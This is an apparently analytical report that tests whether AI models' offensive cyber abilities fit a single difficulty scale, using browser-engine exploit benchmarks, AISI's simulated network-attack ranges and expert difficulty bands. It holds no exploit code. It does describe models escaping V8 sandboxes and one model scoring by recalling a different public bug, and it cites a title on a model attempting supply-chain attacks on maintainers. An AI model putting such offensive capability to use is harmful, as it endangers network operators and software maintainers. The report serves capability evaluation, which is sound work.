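Accounts differ on who ran the tests. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee and Brumley write that they alone conducted all the experiments. Either way, the models worked in the same harness.

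### Models that change places

No model reached a harder tier on more bugs than an easier one, but the ranking of the models changes between tiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered fewer bugs than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 (23 against 24 and 27), but got inside the sandbox on more bugs (16 against 12 and 13). GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox on two bugs and Gemini on none. Kimi K2.6 triggered more bugs than GLM 5.1 (16 against 13), but GLM got inside the sandbox on three bugs and Kimi on none.

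Differences this small could easily be chance, but if these changes in rank were real, no single number could order the models at every tier. Every model was tested on the same 41 bugs, so only the bugs on which two models differ can show which of them is better. If the models were equally good, each of those bugs would be as likely to favour one as the other.

Gemini led Opus by four bugs inside the sandbox. This lead would be the strongest evidence of a real difference if the two models had differed on exactly four bugs, all in Gemini's favour. Even then, a split this one-sided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time, as often as four coin tosses come up all heads or all tails, so it would not meet the usual 5% standard. Meeting that standard takes a lead of at least six bugs, and none of the leads behind these changes in rank is larger than four. A change in rank also requires two real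 leads, one in each direction.

Some of the counts depend on very few successful attempts. Out of 123 attempts each, GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox in two, and GLM got inside it in four. Small changes in the test also affect the counts. Automatic reminders to keep working raised GPT-5.5's count inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, which would have put it well ahead of Gemini. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 bugs without the reminders and 16 with them, but only 13 of those bugs were the same.

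The results for individual bugs are a better reason to doubt that the models have a single order. Lee and Brumley published a leaderboard with the highest tier each model reached on each bug. Three of the models do fit a single order at the sandbox tier. GPT-5.5 got inside the sandbox on every bug where Sonnet 4.6 did, and Mythos Preview did on every bug where GPT-5.5 did.

Gemini's results do not fit a single order. It got inside the sandbox on at least six bugs where GPT-5.5 failed, and failed on at least three where GPT-5.5 succeeded. The two models therefore differed on at least nine bugs, though their totals, 16 for Gemini and 13 for GPT-5.5, differ by only three. Luck probably explains part of the disagreement, since each model had only three attempts per bug. But GPT-5.5 got inside the sandbox in 31 of 39 attempts on its 13 bugs, so its successes were mostly not flukes. The two models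 may be good at somewhat different bugs, which would be evidence against a single scale. More attempts per bug would settle whether they are.

### How much of the ladder is built in

Lee and Brumley write that each tier "strictly enables the next". If that were literally true, the tier structure alone would make the counts fall, as in a staged network attack, and the fall would not be evidence of a common task order.

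However, Lee and Brumley told the models that the capabilities were independent, and that pursuing a higher tier did not require achieving every lower one first. These instructions seem closer to the truth. A model does have to reach the flawed code, because code that never runs cannot be exploited. But it can gain controlled access to memory without first making the program crash. Lee and Brumley describe one successful attempt in which Mythos Preview got inside the sandbox before it had produced a crash.

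Some models skipped the triggering tier on a few bugs. According to the leaderboard, Gemini's best result was triggering or higher on 26 bugs, but it passed a triggering check on only 23. On the other three, it must have got inside the sandbox without passing a triggering check. The same comparison shows two such bugs for GPT-5.5 and one for Mythos Preview. If triggering is the easier task, all six cases are Guttman errors.

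Exceptions are uncommon, making up six of the 64 cases in which one of the three models got inside the sandbox, or about 9%. The scalability coefficient H can also be calculated for a single model by treating the 41 bugs as the test-takers. Gemini had three exceptions, compared with about seven expected if its results at the two tiers were unrelated, which gives an H of 0.57. That would count as a strong scale by the usual cut-offs, although it means less here than it would for tasks that models attempt separately.

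The way Lee and Brumley combined the attempts may also have hidden other exceptions. Suppose a model triggers a bug in its first attempt but gets no further, and in its second gets inside the sandbox without passing a triggering check. The combined record contains both passes, so the exception in the second attempt disappears. Combining attempts can remove such exceptions but cannot create them.

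The headline score goes further by giving a model credit for all 16 checks as soon as it achieves arbitrary code execution, which ends the attempt. Generality Labs' *ExploitBench*, a version of the benchmark that other testers can run, uses the same rule. The rule is sensible for measuring danger, because an attacker who can run any program on the target has little need to demonstrate anything less. But it assumes, without testing, that a model that achieves arbitrary code execution could also pass the remaining checks.

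Scoring each bug as one item, by the highest tier reached, would avoid counting dependent tiers as separate evidence and still leave 41 items. The small number of models is a bigger limitation. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox, so the order of the top two tiers depends on two models, one of which contributed two bugs.

### The step out of the sandbox

Lee and Brumley also estimated each model's chance of reaching a tier once it had reached the one below. They put Mythos Preview's chance of getting from inside the sandbox to beyond it at "essentially 1", and conclude that no tier on the ladder marked the limit of its ability.

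This figure is misleading because it covers only the 21 bugs on which Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox, so success was guaranteed. Mythos Preview got inside the sandbox on 35 bugs, so the relevant rate is 21 of 35, or 60%. The rate per attempt is lower still. Of the 99 attempts that got inside the sandbox, 41 got beyond it, or about 41%.

The table below compares Mythos Preview with the four other models that regularly got inside the sandbox: Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each rate is a tier's count divided by the count for the tier below. The rates are slightly off because models skipped a tier on a few bugs.

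| Step | Mythos Preview | Four other models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the code → triggering | 37 of 41 (90%) | 95 of 163 (58%) |
| Triggering → inside the sandbox | 35 of 37 (95%) | 51 of 95 (54%) |
| Inside → beyond the sandbox | 21 of 35 (60%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |
| Beyond the sandbox → full control | 18 of 21 (86%) | 1 of 2 |

The corrected figure fits a common order better than the original one did. Getting out of the sandbox was the hardest step for Mythos Preview, as it was for the four other models. Cheng and colleagues call this step the next "capability cliff". The steps do not get steadily harder, though, since Mythos Preview usually took full control once it was out of the sandbox.

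The size of the gap between Mythos Preview and the other models is harder to fit to the Rasch model, which requires the ratio between two models' odds of success to be the same on every task. If each step in the table is treated as a separate task, Mythos Preview's odds were about 7 times those of the other four models at triggering, 15 times at getting inside the sandbox and 37 times at getting out. This suggests that the later steps separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, which the two-parameter model allows.

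But these factors are very uncertain. The last one depends on two successes in 51 cases, and the middle one on Mythos Preview's two failures in 37. The bugs also differ from step to step, since each model attempts the later steps only on bugs where it got that far. The figures justify little beyond fitting both statistical models to a larger sample.

Lee and Brumley think it is unlikely that the weaker models failed because they ran out of turns, since the failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. They add that each step took roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, so a longer limit would not have helped much.

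Their first argument is reasonable, but the second does not match their own figures. In successful attempts, Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to reach the code, 139 to get inside the sandbox and 206 to get beyond it. Each average is roughly one and a half to two times the one before. The standard deviation for getting beyond the sandbox was 67 turns, so some of the successful escapes must have come fairly close to the limit. A few failed attempts might have succeeded with more turns.

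### Some kinds of bug are harder than others

A model's progress also depended on the kind of bug. Models got furthest on a group of bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that lets web pages run demanding programs. They made much less progress on bugs in the just-in-time compiler, the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into faster machine code while a page is running. Several of the publicly available models got inside the sandbox on WebAssembly bugs, but Lee and Brumley write that none did so on a compiler bug.

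Their explanation is that a WebAssembly bug usually involves a small set of rules and a few nearby pieces of code, so a model can reason about it from start to finish. To understand a compiler bug, the model has to follow the code through several rounds of optimisation and work out when each happens. That would make compiler bugs harder for nearly anyone.

Part of the difference comes from how triggering is measured. A compiler bug typically makes V8 produce incorrect code without immediately mishandling memory, and the checks for triggering tend to miss this. A model may therefore have triggered some compiler bugs without receiving credit.

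Because results depend on bug type, a statement such as "this model can get inside the sandbox" is hard to interpret. Opus 4.7 got inside on 12 bugs but could not pass even a triggering check on 17 others, so its best result is a weak predictor of how it would do on the next bug. Most of the models would also have looked more advanced on a benchmark with the same tiers but more WebAssembly bugs.

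None of this rules out a single scale. Each combination of bug and tier could have its own difficulty. For example, gaining access to the sandbox through an easy WebAssembly bug could be less difficult than triggering a hard compiler bug. The scale would then have many more than five levels, and they would not correspond neatly to the tiers. A single scale would fail only if the relative difficulty of the two kinds of bug varied from model to model.

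Lee and Brumley found that bug type largely stopped predicting success for Mythos Preview. Of its 18 completed exploits, six were for WebAssembly bugs, three were for bugs in the compiler and related components, and nine were for an older group of bugs.

The list shows that Mythos Preview can exploit several kinds of bug, but not that it exploits them all equally easily. Comparing success rates would require the number of bugs of each type as well as the number of successes. Half of the successes come from a group that Lee and Brumley defined by the bugs' age, so it could contain bugs of any type.

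If the effect really did disappear, it would be a problem for the Rasch model. If compiler bugs were 2 units harder than WebAssembly bugs on the Rasch scale, a model that completed 60% of the WebAssembly bugs would complete about 17% of the compiler bugs. The gap would shrink to a few percentage points only for a model that completed nearly all the WebAssembly bugs, for example 99% of them and 93% of the compiler bugs. Mythos Preview completed only 44% of the bugs overall, so the gap should still have been obvious.

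The leaderboard also allows a comparison that does not depend on how the bugs are sorted into types. Mythos Preview got inside the sandbox on 35 bugs, and GPT-5.5 also got inside on 13 of them. Mythos Preview completed the exploit on 7 of those 13 bugs (54%) and on 11 of the other 22 (50%). Among these bugs, whether GPT-5.5 got inside was therefore almost no help in predicting whether Mythos Preview would complete the exploit.

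This agrees with Lee and Brumley's finding, but it could also mean that the properties that make a bug easy to start exploiting differ from those that make the exploit easy to finish. A bug that gives quick access to the sandbox may offer no easy way out of it. The five tiers would then not measure one kind of difficulty, even for a single model. Thirty-five bugs are too few to tell these explanations apart.

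### Later scores and a saturated ladder

GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on the benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also gives 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, gives 78% for Claude Fable 5.

Comparing these scores with Mythos Preview's 68% on the public leaderboard requires some care. The leaderboard's main figure is the average share of checks that a model passes across its attempts, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more generous method that combines five attempts at each bug. On one bug, for example, Mythos Preview averaged 9.3 checks out of 16 over three attempts, even though at least one of them achieved code execution. The same attempts would earn all 16 under OpenAI's method.

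Astra scored 100%, meaning it achieved arbitrary code execution at least once in five attempts on every task, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The score doesn't show how the tiers rank for Astra, because a model that reaches the top tier gets credit for all the tiers below it.

The result does not show that Astra exploited all 41 bugs. OpenAI warns that the model may have benefited from exposure to old vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's example, Astra failed to build a working exploit from the bug it had been given, CVE-2023-6702, but earned full marks by recalling a different public bug and using it to achieve code execution.

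Mythos Preview had succeeded with the same bug. Cheng and colleagues report that its exploit worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits were unreliable. Lee had privately discussed Mythos Preview's approach with the developer of one of those exploits, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. So, at least in the attempt that OpenAI describes, the model with the perfect score failed at something a lower-scoring model had done well. One attempt is weak evidence against a single ordered scale, but the scores alone would not show this reversal.

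To reduce the chance that Astra had seen the bugs in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% for code execution, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test.

The fall from 100% to 39% does not measure how much Astra had memorised, because other things changed between the tests. Lee and Brumley's bugs came from a public tracker of V8 exploits, while OpenAI notes that some of its new bugs may not permit code execution. The new test covers official releases of Chrome as well as V8. The 39% figure is also presumably an average over several attempts, not the share of bugs that Astra exploited at least once, because 39.0% of 20 bugs is 7.8.

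The new test shows that the turn limit can matter. OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% score to the 300-turn limit and reports that the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Lee and Brumley argued that models were not running out of turns. That may have been true of the models they tested, but it does not apply to Sol.

The original 41 bugs can still be useful for comparing weaker models, including those anyone can download. They can also show how many turns or tokens a strong model needs to reach each tier and how often it succeeds on a single attempt. Both can vary long after the best-of-five score has reached 100%.

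Tests on new bugs would be more informative about the ladder itself if testers published the results for every tier. OpenAI reported only code execution for its 20 new bugs, so its figures cannot show whether Sol failed mostly at escaping the sandbox, as GPT-5.5 did, or at another stage.

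## Evidence from simulated network attacks

Results from two of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, can test whether a complete network attack belongs above a single working exploit on a scale of hacking skill. Most scales put it there because an attack seems to include exploits and much else. One model completed The Last Ones but could not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the bugs in ExploitBench.

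### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a small simulated company network in which AISI planted weaknesses along a 32-step path through it. According to The Decoder, the model starts without any login details and has to find weak points, steal credentials and move between machines until it reaches a protected database. The attack begins inside the network, so The Last Ones does not test breaking in from outside.

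Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

That July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts. By then four publicly released closed models had finished the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Refusals probably explain little of the gap, because the testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

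### Why the average step is not a measure of ability

The averages of 11, 17 and 28.5 don't reliably give positions on a scale, because they depend on where the hard steps fall. For example, a ten-step range might have nine steps that a model always passes and one that it passes half the time. The model would average 9.5 steps if the hard step came last but 5 if it came first, even though the model and the ten tasks are the same.

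The steps vary in difficulty, so the number of steps between two models doesn't reliably measure the gap in their ability. Kimi K3 was 6 steps ahead of GLM-5.2 and 11.5 behind the best US models, but its ability could still be closer to that of the US models if the 6 steps include a very hard task and the 11.5 are mostly routine work.

A model that gets stuck on a hard step also isn't tested on the later ones, as AISI found with Cooling Tower. An attempt that ends at step 17 provides no information about the remaining 15 steps.

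An average can also depend heavily on one run. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps over ten runs, but one of those runs completed all 32 steps, so the other nine must have averaged only about 15. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 without completing any run, so Kimi K3's one-step lead comes entirely from its single complete run. If two more of its runs had reached the end, Kimi K3's average would have risen by more than three steps, closing much of its five-step gap with the April version of Mythos Preview.

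Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. AISI found that recent models benefit more than older ones from larger budgets, so a different limit could change the gaps between models as well as their averages.

The share of attempts that reach the end is easier to interpret, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If Kimi K3 and the April version of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as 1 success against 3 would occur more than half the time. A gap as large as 1 against 7 would occur only about 2% of the time, so Kimi K3 is probably worse at this range than the best US model.

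### A complete attack without a browser exploit

UK AISI / CAISI also ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 browser-engine bugs. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of them, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. If a complete attack is ranked as the hardest task, this result is a Guttman error, because Kimi K3 passed the harder task and failed the easier one.

The simplest explanation is that the ladder had the two tasks in the wrong order. To complete The Last Ones, a model has to exploit the weaknesses that AISI planted in a poorly defended network, but it does not have to escape from a browser engine's sandbox. Building exploits, like doing reconnaissance, ranges widely in difficulty, and a network attack may require only easy exploits.

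A long attack can also be hard to finish even if no single step is hard. A model with a 93% chance of passing each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish about one attempt in ten, as Kimi K3 did. Real models can retry, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that finishing occasionally may depend more on reliability than on any advanced skill.

Kimi K3's results are therefore not evidence of two dimensions. If The Last Ones is easier than the browser exploits, a model of middling ability should finish it and fail the exploits. But if another model achieved code execution on browser bugs and repeatedly failed to finish The Last Ones, no single ability score could account for both models' results.

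GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern as Kimi K3. It finished The Last Ones at least twice in ten attempts but achieved code execution on none of the 41 bugs in Lee and Brumley's standard harness. Kimi K3's results alone are only weak evidence of which test is easier. If each of its ten range attempts and each of the 41 bugs had offered the same chance of success, a single success would have fallen on the range about 20% of the time. Two successes, the minimum for GPT-5.5, would both have fallen on the range 3.5% of the time.

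Even so, the difference may not be entirely due to skill. Lee and Brumley stopped each attempt after 300 turns, a very different limit from 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 also did achieve code execution when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. A harness that suits the range better than the exploit task could produce the same pattern.

The results are weak evidence for a single dimension. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, scoring 32% overall on ExploitBench to GLM-5.2's 24%, and the best US models beat both models on each test. Three models would fall in the same order on two unrelated tests one time in six. The agreement here means even less, because the third entry is a group of models that UK AISI / CAISI picked out as the most capable.

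### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI's comparison of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 comes closest to a reverse pattern. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level puzzle attempts and Mythos Preview 68.6%. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 2. If both differences were real, GPT-5.5 would be better at isolated puzzles and Mythos Preview at long attacks, which could not happen on a single scale where success at every task rises with ability.

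Neither difference is large enough to support that conclusion. The puzzle gap is 2.8 percentage points, and Mythos Preview's own expert-level score changed by more than that between two AISI reports, the earlier of which put it at 73%. The published percentages are also consistent with 105 attempts, such as five at each of 21 tasks. If AISI calculated them that way, GPT-5.5 passed 75 attempts and Mythos Preview passed 72.

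The two models differ by one attempt in ten on the range, and a later AISI post gave GPT-5.5's count as 3 of 10, which would make them level. That post also reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time, so this result alone does not show that the newer version was better at The Last Ones. Its first completions of Cooling Tower are separate evidence that it had improved.

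The puzzle results can't be used to rank the two leading models, but they do show that both are ahead of the next two. GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of the expert-level attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 48.6%, roughly 16 to 23 points below the leaders.

The puzzles are also becoming too easy for the strongest models. On AISI's six longest tasks, which would each take a human expert at least eight hours, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt within the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. A test this easy could not reveal a difference in the skills needed for long attacks, even if there were one.

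### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than The Last Ones. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted attack route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

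A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra completed the simulated network attack in all 12 runs in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but AISI cautioned that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

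The hardened range has no planted route, which removes one weakness of The Last Ones as evidence for a scale. AISI did not fix the order of the steps, so the design alone cannot explain an orderly sequence of passes. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It may be an extension of the ability those ranges measured, or a separate research skill they did not require. The results cannot show which, because they cover only three models, each scored all or nothing.

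The conditions of the test limit what the perfect scores mean:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network ran automated security software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off some of the protections built into Windows.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They still had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network.
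- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and its goal was narrow.

Two of these conditions are especially relevant to whether offensive skills form a single ordered scale. Because no one was watching, the range did not test whether the models could avoid detection by a security team. Because the models started with a foothold, it also did not fully test breaking in from outside, which The Last Ones leaves out by design. The two ranges are AISI's best-known tests of a complete attack, yet a model can pass both without demonstrating these two skills, which a real attacker might need. Inferring the skills from a pass would assume that a single ordered scale exists, which is the question this report is trying to answer.

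Success rate on Zero Energy no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, but time and cost per run still do. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra therefore takes about 2.8 times as long and costs about 2.6 times as much, but this does not mean it is less able by the same factor, because time and cost also depend on how fast a model runs and what its developer charges.

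### Whether one order fits all the results

The table below combines the range results with those for arbitrary code execution on V8 bugs. A dash marks a missing result. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploit figure comes from OpenAI's newer set of 20 bugs. OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's exploit figure as 100%, counting the best of five attempts at each task.

| Model | The Last Ones | Code execution on ExploitBench | Zero Energy |
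|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 41 bugs | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 0 of 41 bugs | Not tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 18 of 41 bugs | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 5.5% on newer bugs | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | Every task | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

If a single success counts as a pass, the results on the three tests fit a single order of difficulty, with The Last Ones easiest, code execution on a V8 bug next, and Zero Energy hardest. No model passes a harder test and fails an easier one.

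But the perfect fit is not evidence for a single scale, because no model in the table could have broken this order. Only Kimi K3, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have results on both The Last Ones and ExploitBench, and all three finished The Last Ones. A Guttman error requires a model that fails the easier test, so the expected and observed numbers of errors for this pair are both zero, and the scalability coefficient H, 1 − 0/0, is undefined. H is also undefined for ExploitBench and Zero Energy, because both models with results on the two tests had achieved code execution.

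Success rates, which are a stricter measure than whether a model ever passes, weakly suggest that the tasks have no common order of difficulty. GPT-5.5 did better on The Last Ones range than on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did the opposite in April, finishing 30% of its range attempts and achieving code execution on 44% of the bugs. With so few attempts, the difference between 30% and 44% could easily be chance, and the newer version's 60% on the range reverses it. The percentages also count different things, since Mythos Preview had three attempts at each bug and needed only one success.

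Zero Energy's place in the order is also uncertain, because no model in the table has results on both it and The Last Ones. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder, but Thesis9 reports that it cannot say by how much, and the accidental foothold made the range easier than AISI had intended. Running Mythos Preview or Kimi K3 on Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol on The Last Ones, would allow a direct comparison of the two ranges.

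To test for a second dimension, AISI would need a model likely to break the order. Opus 4.6 failed The Last Ones, so a single successful V8 exploit would make it the first exception. That seems unlikely, since the newer Opus 4.7 achieved code execution on none of the 41 bugs. A model trained heavily on browser exploits but poor at long tasks would be a better candidate.

AISI plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. That would turn one item into two and show whether the models best at moving through a network are also best at getting into it.

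## Evidence from difficulty ratings made by people

Before any model attempts a cyber task, testers usually rate its difficulty by judging how hard it would be for a person. These ratings allow a fairer test of whether tasks have the same order of difficulty across models than the models' own pass rates do. Ratings made in advance can turn out to be wrong, while ranking tasks by pass rate always produces some order.

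Some ratings come from experts, who judge how much experience a task demands or score the features that make it difficult. For example, AISI's apprentice-level puzzles suit someone with roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, and its practitioner-level puzzles suit someone with three to ten. Other testers rate a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, which they measure or estimate. For puzzles from past competitions, they can also use the first-solve time, which is the time from a puzzle's release to the first correct answer from any team.

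Nobody designed these measures for AI models. Years of experience mostly reflect knowledge, which a model may have picked up in training. The time a person takes includes reading and typing, which models do much faster.

### The FrontierCyber bands

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the most recent test of expert ratings, which uses real phones, databases, browsers and other current products. Each challenge gives a model a starting position and an objective, such as reading a protected file, but no hint about where to look. Irregular does not plant flaws in the up-to-date products, so nobody knows the solution in advance.

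The challenges are hard to rate, so Irregular predicts each one's difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely researchers have already examined the product, how many steps an attack would probably need, and how strong the defences are. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands.

In September 2026, Irregular reported the following results for two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges.

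| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges. Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the rest, but it did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones.

Whether these differences are real depends on how many challenges each band contains, and Irregular gave neither those numbers nor error bars. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports seven Elite challenges, which leaves 219 for the other bands. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the only band sizes that reproduce both models' percentages and totals have 35, 43 or 49 Easy challenges, 81 to 124 Medium ones, and 46 to 103 Hard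 ones.

With any of these sizes, a gap as large as Astra's nine points between Medium and Hard would occur by chance about 20 to 25% of the time. Sol's results are even less precise. Its true success rate on Easy challenges could be about 11 points higher than on Hard ones, or about 16 points lower. These estimates treat the challenges as independent, but many probably share a target, so the real uncertainty is larger.

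Astra's 33-point gap between Easy and Medium is far too large to be explained by chance, so the Easy label carries some information. Elite also looks harder than Hard. If it were not, Astra would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven Elite challenges. Sol would have had about a 27% chance, so its failure on all seven is much weaker evidence.

Costs from Irregular's other tests follow a similar pattern. AISI reported that an average run cost under $1 on the easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on some of the harder ones. The labels at the two ends seem to reflect how much work a model has to do, but the costs of medium and hard challenges largely overlap.

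### Reading a level from the curve

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) gives a rule for turning results like these into one number. The tester plots a model's success rate at each difficulty level and chooses a cut-off, for example 10%. The model's level is the difficulty at which its curve crosses the cut-off.

The rule works only if the success rate falls as difficulty rises. Irregular wrote that the success rate typically does not increase as tasks get harder, and that it is near 100% on easy tasks and near zero on the hardest. The table below shows, for several cut-offs, that the FrontierCyber results do not follow this pattern.

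| Cut-off | Where Sol exceeds it | Where Astra exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Easy, Medium, Hard | Easy, Medium, Hard |
| 16% | Hard only | Easy, Medium, Hard |
| 20% | Nowhere | Easy, Medium, Hard |
| 35% | Nowhere | Easy and Hard |
| 50% | Nowhere | Easy |

With a cut-off of 16%, Sol fails Easy and Medium but passes Hard. A tester who started with the easiest band and stopped at the first failure would give Sol no level, while one who looked for the hardest band it passed would put it at Hard. With a cut-off of 35%, the first method would put Astra at Easy and the second would put it at Hard.

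A flat curve is a problem even when the rule produces a clear result. With a cut-off of 10%, both models are rated Hard, although Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Raising the cut-off from 13% to 18% would drop Sol from Hard to no level, because all three of its rates lie between those two values.

Irregular wrote the rule for evaluations in general and acknowledged that a single number loses information. But in describing FrontierCyber, it defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty level the model can reach. By that definition, Sol would be a Hard-level model because it solved 17% of the Hard challenges, even though it failed 86% of the Easy ones.

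Neighbouring bands could be merged whenever the harder one has the higher success rate. Sol would then have a single rate of about 16% for everything below Elite, and Astra would have 63% on Easy and between 32% and 35% on Medium and Hard combined. This would be a more accurate summary than four separate levels. However, merging ensures that the rates never rise with difficulty, so the merged rates are not evidence that the ratings were right.

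Irregular instead adjusts its difficulty estimates after a run, using the solutions and partial solutions that models found. This should improve the estimates, but it has a similar drawback. If raters moved challenges from Hard to Easy because models kept solving them, success rates for the models already tested would fall neatly from the easier bands to the harder ones. Only results from new models could show whether the revised order was accurate.

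### Wrong labels and second abilities

The FrontierCyber results are evidence that people put some challenges in the wrong order of difficulty, but not yet that models differ along more than one dimension.

A single ability could determine which challenges a model can solve even if its success rates are similar across bands, as Sol's are. If raters cannot tell which products contain an easily found flaw, each band would contain a mixture of easy and hard challenges. Sorting the challenges by their actual difficulty would still reveal a single ordered scale.

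Irregular accepts that any single difficulty prediction can be inaccurate and recommends judging a model on the whole suite. That would work if the errors were random and modest, because they would partly cancel out within each band and success would still fall from Easy to Hard. Sol's results show no sign of such a fall across about 219 challenges. Either the errors are large or the raters consistently misjudge something, such as how much protection a heavily examined product has.

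To find a second dimension, a tester would need to know which challenges each model solved. If the skills formed a perfect single scale, Astra would solve all 34 of the challenges that Sol solved and 52 more. Irregular reported that Astra exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, as expected of a stronger model. Challenges that Sol solved and Astra failed would be better evidence of a second dimension. A few could be due to chance, but if Astra repeatedly failed the same kind of challenge, a single ability would explain the results poorly.

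The band totals contain one sign that a simple scale might not fit. Astra's odds of success were about 10 times Sol's on Easy challenges, but 2.4 times on Medium and 3.1 times on Hard. The Rasch model requires the same ratio on every task, though averages over bands of mixed difficulty need not match it exactly. The Easy challenges may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, which the two-parameter model allows with a single ability. Or they may happen to need a skill that improved more than others from Sol to Astra.

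A challenge's difficulty can also change over time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a challenge in which Sol found a bug fix that developers had published 55 minutes before the test began. The product under test did not yet have the fix, and Sol worked out how to exploit the flaw. A difficulty rating made before the fix was published would have been out of date when the test began.

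Sol's overall score shows the same problem. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in an earlier version of FrontierCyber and 34 of 226 (15%) in the later one. The difference could be due to chance, a different mix of challenges or easier targets. Irregular warns against comparing results from June and September even on an unchanged set, because vulnerabilities become public in the meantime. Difficulty ratings for a fixed set of real systems would therefore need continual updating.

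### SOLVE+ and the choice between a profile and a total

The ratings so far give each task a single difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* presents a system for scoring the difficulty of finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. An older Irregular test suite defined its five difficulty levels as ranges of that score. Irregular later extended the system because a full operation also requires other skills.

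Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* scores six capabilities:

- vulnerability research
- exploit development
- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance
- operational security, which includes evasion
- social engineering, or deceiving people
- planning and orchestration

The people who design a test divide it into steps and score the first five capabilities separately for each step, usually from 0 to 10. A formula then combines these scores, written c₁ to c₅:

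step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses the exponential. Subtracting 4 removes the contribution of capabilities that score 0, since each adds e⁰ = 1.

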